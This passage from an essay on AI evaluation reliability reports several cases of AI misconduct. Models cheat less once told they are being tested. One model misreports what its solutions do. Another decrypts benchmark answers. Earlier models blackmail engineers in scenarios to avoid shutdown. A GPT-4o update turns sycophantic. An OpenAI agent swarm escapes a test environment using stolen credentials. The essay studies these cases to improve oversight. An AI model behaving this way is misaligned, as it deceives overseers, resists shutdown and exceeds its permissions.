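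Small differences between the scores mean little. All the AI models tended to take conversations written by Anthropic's Claude for real ones, so the choice of transcripts could change the ranking. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, and it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often trivial, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution".

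An AI model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that when models say in their reasoning that they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. If this held generally, evaluation awareness would have little practical importance.

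Test results for the latest AI models may not hold outside the tests. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with an environment that tempts AI models to cheat on a task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

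The result comes from a couple of days' work in one environment, and the author calls it tentative. If it is right, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating about fivefold. The gap could be larger, because the model may have suspected it was being tested in some of the runs without the extra sentence.

Anthropic's own measurements suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Its researchers use tools that read an AI model's internal activity. These tools matter because the model does not always mention that it is aware of being tested, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per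 cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 32, 35 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card does not estimate how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

An AI model that recognizes it is being tested could behave better than it would with customers, or worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Li and colleagues mention both possibilities.

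Suppose an audit finds no serious misbehaviour in 10,000 transcripts, but 43 per cent of them are worthless because the AI model recognised the test and behaved accordingly. The other 5,700 still give an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour of 3 ÷ 5,700, or about 5 in 10,000 instead of 3. That is a small loss, but the calculation assumes that the worthless transcripts were a random selection, which they probably were not. The scenarios that look most artificial tend to be the extreme ones, in which an AI model could blackmail somebody or escape its controls, and developers need tests of those situations most.

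Evaluators have sometimes refused to infer from test results how a model will behave outside the tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading AI model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. Anthropic withheld the full results of the blackmail and murder scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 for the same reason, and both decisions seem right.

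A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of hard web searches, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A score obtained this way is evidence of some ability, but not of the web-searching ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

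One remedy is to make tests look like real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues as tests, about the same share as for real traffic. These conversations look real because they begin with real user messages, but for the same reason they contain few of the rare and dangerous situations.

### Training on the test

Developers can also spoil an evaluation by training an AI model on cases that resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started from a test that puts AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas, where earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

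Training an older Claude model on cases like those in a test for misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

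In the first result, the good score shows only that the calibration worked. Without the separate audits, the AI model would have appeared safer to the researchers. The second result is more encouraging because a good score on a test unlike the training is evidence of a broader change. That evidence still comes from tests on older AI models, and the audits, like any other evaluation, are open to doubts about whether the model detected that it was being tested.

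### Beyond the longest tasks

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure of ability called the time horizon. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. They then fit a curve to the AI model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert takes on the task, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the AI model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the AI model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

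To estimate an AI model's time horizon, h, METR needs tasks that the model fails. People could do most of the tasks behind the original measure in eight hours or less, and in February 2026 METR wrote that even its expanded set was "nearly saturated". The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The set contains 228 tasks, but the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the estimate depends mainly on tasks near the model's limit, and few of the tasks are that long.

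METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If an AI model completes every task, METR can set a lower limit on its ability but learns almost nothing about the upper limit. As with the rule of three, a run without failures sets a limit on only one side.

Even below 16 hours, the time-horizon figure applies only to software tasks. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between success and the price of the job, which one would expect to be a fair proxy for its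 length. Quoting "a time horizon of ten hours" without the words "on software tasks" omits the domain of validity.

METR also found that, until March 2026, its own program had added a penalty term that kept it from finding the best-fitting values of h and β. This was a verification failure, like the one at Sleipner, and better tasks would not have exposed it.

A test of bad behaviour also becomes less informative when nearly every score is zero, because it cannot show whether the behaviour has gone or now occurs in other settings. On peralice's benchmark of temptations to cheat, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments and cheated in about 10 per cent of runs overall, against about 30 per cent for the next most honest AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. In some of the cases where it did cheat, Fable 5.2 misreported what its solutions did, and peralice's impression was that in other settings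 it lies, exaggerates and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

### When old results cover a new AI model

AI developers release new versions of their models too often to repeat every study, so they usually run a standard set of tests on each new version and compare the results with those of a model they have already assessed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, relies partly on earlier assessments. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. It kept Opus 5.5 below the higher threshold because its results differed only modestly from those of an earlier AI model, Mythos 5.1, and because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards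 it already used for two earlier AI models. It also carried over its August conclusion that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning an AI model acting on aims its developers did not intend.

In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

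Comparing each version with the last one can hide a gradual increase in risk, as the space shuttle's O-rings also illustrate. If every release were 10 per cent more dangerous than the one before, none would look very different from its predecessor, but after ten releases the risk would be 2.6 times the original. A fixed threshold prevents this, provided somebody has decided in advance what result would cross it.

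*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November system card. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model was still below the higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what number would have changed that judgment, and he was not convinced that the method would catch the decisive step before it happened.

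The EU's Code of Practice has a formal rule for when developers can rely on another AI model's compliance. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign it must have independent evaluators test their models, unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator or can show that the new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This comparison rests partly on benchmark scores.

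Relying on an earlier model's test results when a new model scores similarly is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, but similar scores are weak evidence of similar behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The researchers had not set out to change the models' accuracy, just as the engineers who moved Ariane 4's guidance unit to Ariane 5 had not meant to change its software. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that also changed the model's behaviour in ways the company had not expected, and withdrew it within days.

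The comparison by Williams and colleagues gives the practice some support, since GPT-5.2's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as the simulation did overall. But reusing the earlier rates cannot predict any change, and in 11 of the 20 categories the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more during the life of one model than between releases, partly because the company adjusts the instructions that accompany each conversation. Evidence about a released product can therefore go out of date without a new version. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories have to submit a safety report before release and update it as the risks evolve, which they can do only if they keep measuring.

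## Caveats in AI risk reports, and which engineering lessons carry over

An AI evaluation result usually passes through several people before someone uses it to approve a release, so caveats can drop out on the way, as they did at NASA in 2003. No accident board has reconstructed this process inside an AI company. Outsiders learn about it mostly from the companies themselves, from reviewers whose reports the companies may redact, and from former employees.

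### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

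OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including one that rewarded the model for answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand were worried about its tone, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than these vague concerns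 and launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. Such tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the company had just added to the training. Users' approval of a model trained to win their approval was closer to a repeat of the calibration than to a validation of the result. The testers' impressions were more independent, but they were hard to quantify, as Roger Boisjoly's worry about cold O-rings had been.

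OpenAI now allows problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish the known limitations of small updates. These changes address what went wrong. But OpenAI does not say how often testers feel that something is off before a launch that turns out fine. If they feel it before most launches, the feeling is weak evidence, and acting on it would block many harmless updates.

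Unlike the warning about Crater's range, this one did reach the people who made the decision.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report with a section on the danger of AI models automating research, including research on AI. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI and not extra computing power.

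*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), compares Anthropic's public report with a private version that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was able to read. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

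METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

METR then made its own estimate for October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

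With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. Anthropic's public sentence fairly described its central estimate, but it also gave readers the impression that the company had not crossed its own threshold, which the evidence could not show. The sentence that would have corrected this impression appeared only in the private version. Readers learned of it about twelve weeks later, and only because Anthropic had let an outsider compare the two versions.

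Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had met the threshold.

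Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Competitors could use such details, but removing them means readers receive conclusions without the evidence behind them, a process called uncertainty absorption. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

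METR has several times accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but disputed the support for it. METR (2026) reviewed the previous report, from February, and found the evidence inadequate. One of the faults was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. The conclusion about the foam that hit Columbia's tiles was also right, although the argument for it was poor.

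The terms of these reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another section of the August report, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of these reports but now values them because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have withheld. His praise assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst, which readers cannot test.

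### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

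OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also cited a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

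The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also deny leaking a story to the press and describe the internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats then asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

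Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. An employer may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and the three have an interest in their own version. If their version is correct, an outside investigation depended on a few employees who did not know exactly what they were allowed to pass on. That still wouldn't show that OpenAI suppressed a safety finding, because METR's report was already public.

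The main worry in the letter is that the firings will make other staff afraid to speak. That is plausible but very hard to measure, because the evidence would be things people decide not to say. The public knows about the e-mail Rodney Rocha never sent during Columbia's flight only because an accident board investigated afterwards.

### Caveats in summaries written by AI

Readers of a 186-page report may ask an AI model to summarise it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether AI summaries of scientific texts keep the limits of the original. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the originals, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, a finding that a treatment worked in one group of patients might become a statement that it works.

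Most of the models broadened the conclusions they were summarising, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B were the worst, doing so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries written by people (95 per cent interval 3.06 to 7.70).

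The paper's abstract describes this last result as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates it a little because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If people overgeneralised in 20 per cent of summaries (an invented figure), the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 4.85 gives 1.21 to 1, or 55 per cent, which is less than three times the original 20 per cent.

All ten models are now out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which could be better or worse. A company that uses AI to condense its own test results could easily check its model by planting ten known caveats in a document and counting how many remain in the summary. If a document were summarized three times in succession, and each summary kept a given caveat 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about a third of the caveats would remain.

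### Stating a range without agreed variables

Engineers could have written down Crater's tested range in a few lines, because volume, speed and density have standard definitions. Requests to an AI model have no such standard measurements. A developer can list the languages, conversation lengths and tools it tested, and whether a person approved each step, but no standard list of such conditions exists. Testing every combination is also impossible, since ten conditions with five settings each give 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations.

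A partial statement of limits is still useful. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied its conclusion to future models only within a specified scope. This resembles the statement of operating limits that the Ariane 5 inquiry wanted for critical equipment. A list of the behaviours tested before GPT-4o's launch would have shown that sycophancy was missing, but only to a reader who thought to look for it. The same problem arose with the softball, whose smoothness nobody had included among the model's inputs.

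Engineers should also assume that a result from outside the tested range could be too high or too low, which Columbia's debris team failed to do with Crater. This lesson doesn't depend on physics, so it applies fully to AI, for example when a model may have recognised that it was being tested and its score is therefore uncertain.

Someone still has to decide what to do when a risk is unknown, and AI developers have more options than NASA's managers, who could only launch or wait. Developers can release a model to a few customers first, or release it without the tools that would let it do the most harm.

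### Checking without physical laws

At Sleipner, a hand calculation gave the right force because the balance of forces holds for any wall, whatever the computer program calculates. Nobody has found an equivalent law for the behaviour of language models. Researchers can fit trends to past models, but the hand calculation was valuable because it removed the need for that kind of evidence.

Some cheap checks remain. Anyone with the survey responses could have found the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a "no". It is also possible to compare two estimates made in different ways, as Cotra does for the speed-up in Anthropic's research. Progress depends on better software and on more computing power, so if AI doubled the overall pace through software alone, software must have improved about two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes a simple formula in which researchers' labour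 and the computing power for experiments matter equally:

software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. She estimates perhaps ten times after accounting for good ideas becoming harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

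The two numbers agree more closely than one would expect from such rough estimates. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. METR had already warned in its review of the February report that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Still, the comparison rules out reading the 12 as the speed-up of the company's progress, because it describes the speed of individual work.

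A check also has to be independent of what it checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of risk from Claude models. This review takes little effort and may catch errors of reasoning, but a model with a hidden fault could miss it for the same reason the tests did. Sleipner's manual checks had a similar weakness, since engineers examined only the places the faulty calculation had selected.

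### Testing at full scale

Investigators learned what a large block of foam does to a shuttle's wing by firing one at it. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a full-size test is public use, and the closest a developer can get beforehand is a release to a small share of users. Suppose a company whose chatbot is used 100 million times a day sends 1 per cent of those uses to a new model. If it finds no failures in the first day's million uses, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in a million, or 300 failures a day after full release. The upper limit after the 10,000 clean laboratory tests described earlier was 30,000 a day.

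That is a large improvement for one day's work, and bridge designers have nothing like it. But such a trial only catches failures that somebody would notice. OpenAI ran one for the GPT-4o update, but it measured whether users were pleased, so it could not detect a model that pleased them too much.

Companies can also log what their models do after release, but the logs are useful only if the monitoring works. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the site ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that screen use of its models for danger. During those months, the absence of alarms was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

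OpenAI was also able to restore the previous version of GPT-4o within days, but a rollback cannot reverse harms such as a model leaking instructions for a weapon or copying itself to someone else's computers. Developers therefore cannot run a full-size test of the most dangerous behaviour, much like the designers of a nuclear plant's containment building.

### Headlines, limits and new versions

Stating the limits beside the main conclusion takes almost no effort, and nothing about AI makes it harder. METR does this by placing its notice about redactions before its executive summary. In Anthropic's August report, the section on misalignment starts on page 17 and the list of limitations on page 67. The list is good, and it includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow. Someone who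 reads only as far as the executive summary, which begins on page 9, has to trust that its writers included those points.

Better layout would not have changed the Columbia team's opinion of Crater. Nor would it have fixed Anthropic's phrase about a factor of 2, which was misleading because of what the company left out.

Renewing the evidence after a change is easier for AI than for steel joints in one respect, because testing a 36-inch beam takes a laboratory and a new beam each time, while a developer can rerun thousands of prompts automatically. That makes it hard to excuse relying on old results. It is also harder, because AI systems change constantly and small changes can matter. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. It expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, but afterwards wrote that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

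Careful reviews take longer than the tests. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it once did in 32. The tests also become less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, and ai.rud.is attributes Anthropic's lower confidence about automated research partly to its best task-based tests reaching their ceiling. A developer learns almost nothing by repeating such a test on each new version.

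### Can a safety case rest on today's evidence?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since 1992. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests AI models, has published sketches of what a safety case for AI might look like.

One of them, *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), argues that a model is too weak to help much with cyberattacks. It lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks to represent each, and shows that the model fails them. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), whose first author is the same Tomek Korbak, is for a model that might be capable of harm. Its example is an AI agent that works inside a company and could try to leak secrets.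 A red team, playing the attacker, builds versions of the agent designed to leak and runs them against the company's monitoring.

The argument then holds only if the red team brought out the model's full ability to leak, the monitoring works at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer extrapolates conservatively from the test to real use. The last two conditions concern a domain of validity.

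The best argument for this approach is that nobody needs to know the AI model's goals. If the monitoring stops a version that is trying as hard as it can, it should also stop one that may not be trying at all. Engineers would call such a test conservative, but only for the conditions tested. Supporters can also argue that companies will decide whether to release models anyway, and a written case at least exposes the assumptions. Anthropic's August report is organised as numbered claims, so a critic can challenge claim 3.4, for example, without refuting all 186 pages.

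By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) that the field was too young to support high-stakes decisions. Its reasons were that small changes in a prompt's wording can change results considerably and that there were no agreed standards for how much testing is enough. People who write the sketches share some of these doubts. *Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) concludes that many of the assumptions such cases need have not been confidently satisfied and depend on open research problems.

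Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a different objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. For example, the British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had left about 70 per cent of the hazards they listed open or unclassified.

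The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the institute presents its documents as sketches and templates, and the doubters mostly want the science to improve so that safety cases can work. They differ over what to do in the meantime, and the answer depends on the kind of case. An argument that a model is too weak to cause a given harm can rest on current evidence, and METR accepted one for Claude Opus 4.6 in its review of the February report. Such arguments stop holding as models become more capable. The developer then has to make an argument about monitoring or about the model's intentions, and show that test results carry over to real use even though the model may be able to tell tests from real use.

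Current evidence can probably support a safety case for a specific product if its failures would show up in the logs and could be reversed. If a model could cause irreversible harm, the doubters have the better argument, because the failure would show up in the logs too late to correct.
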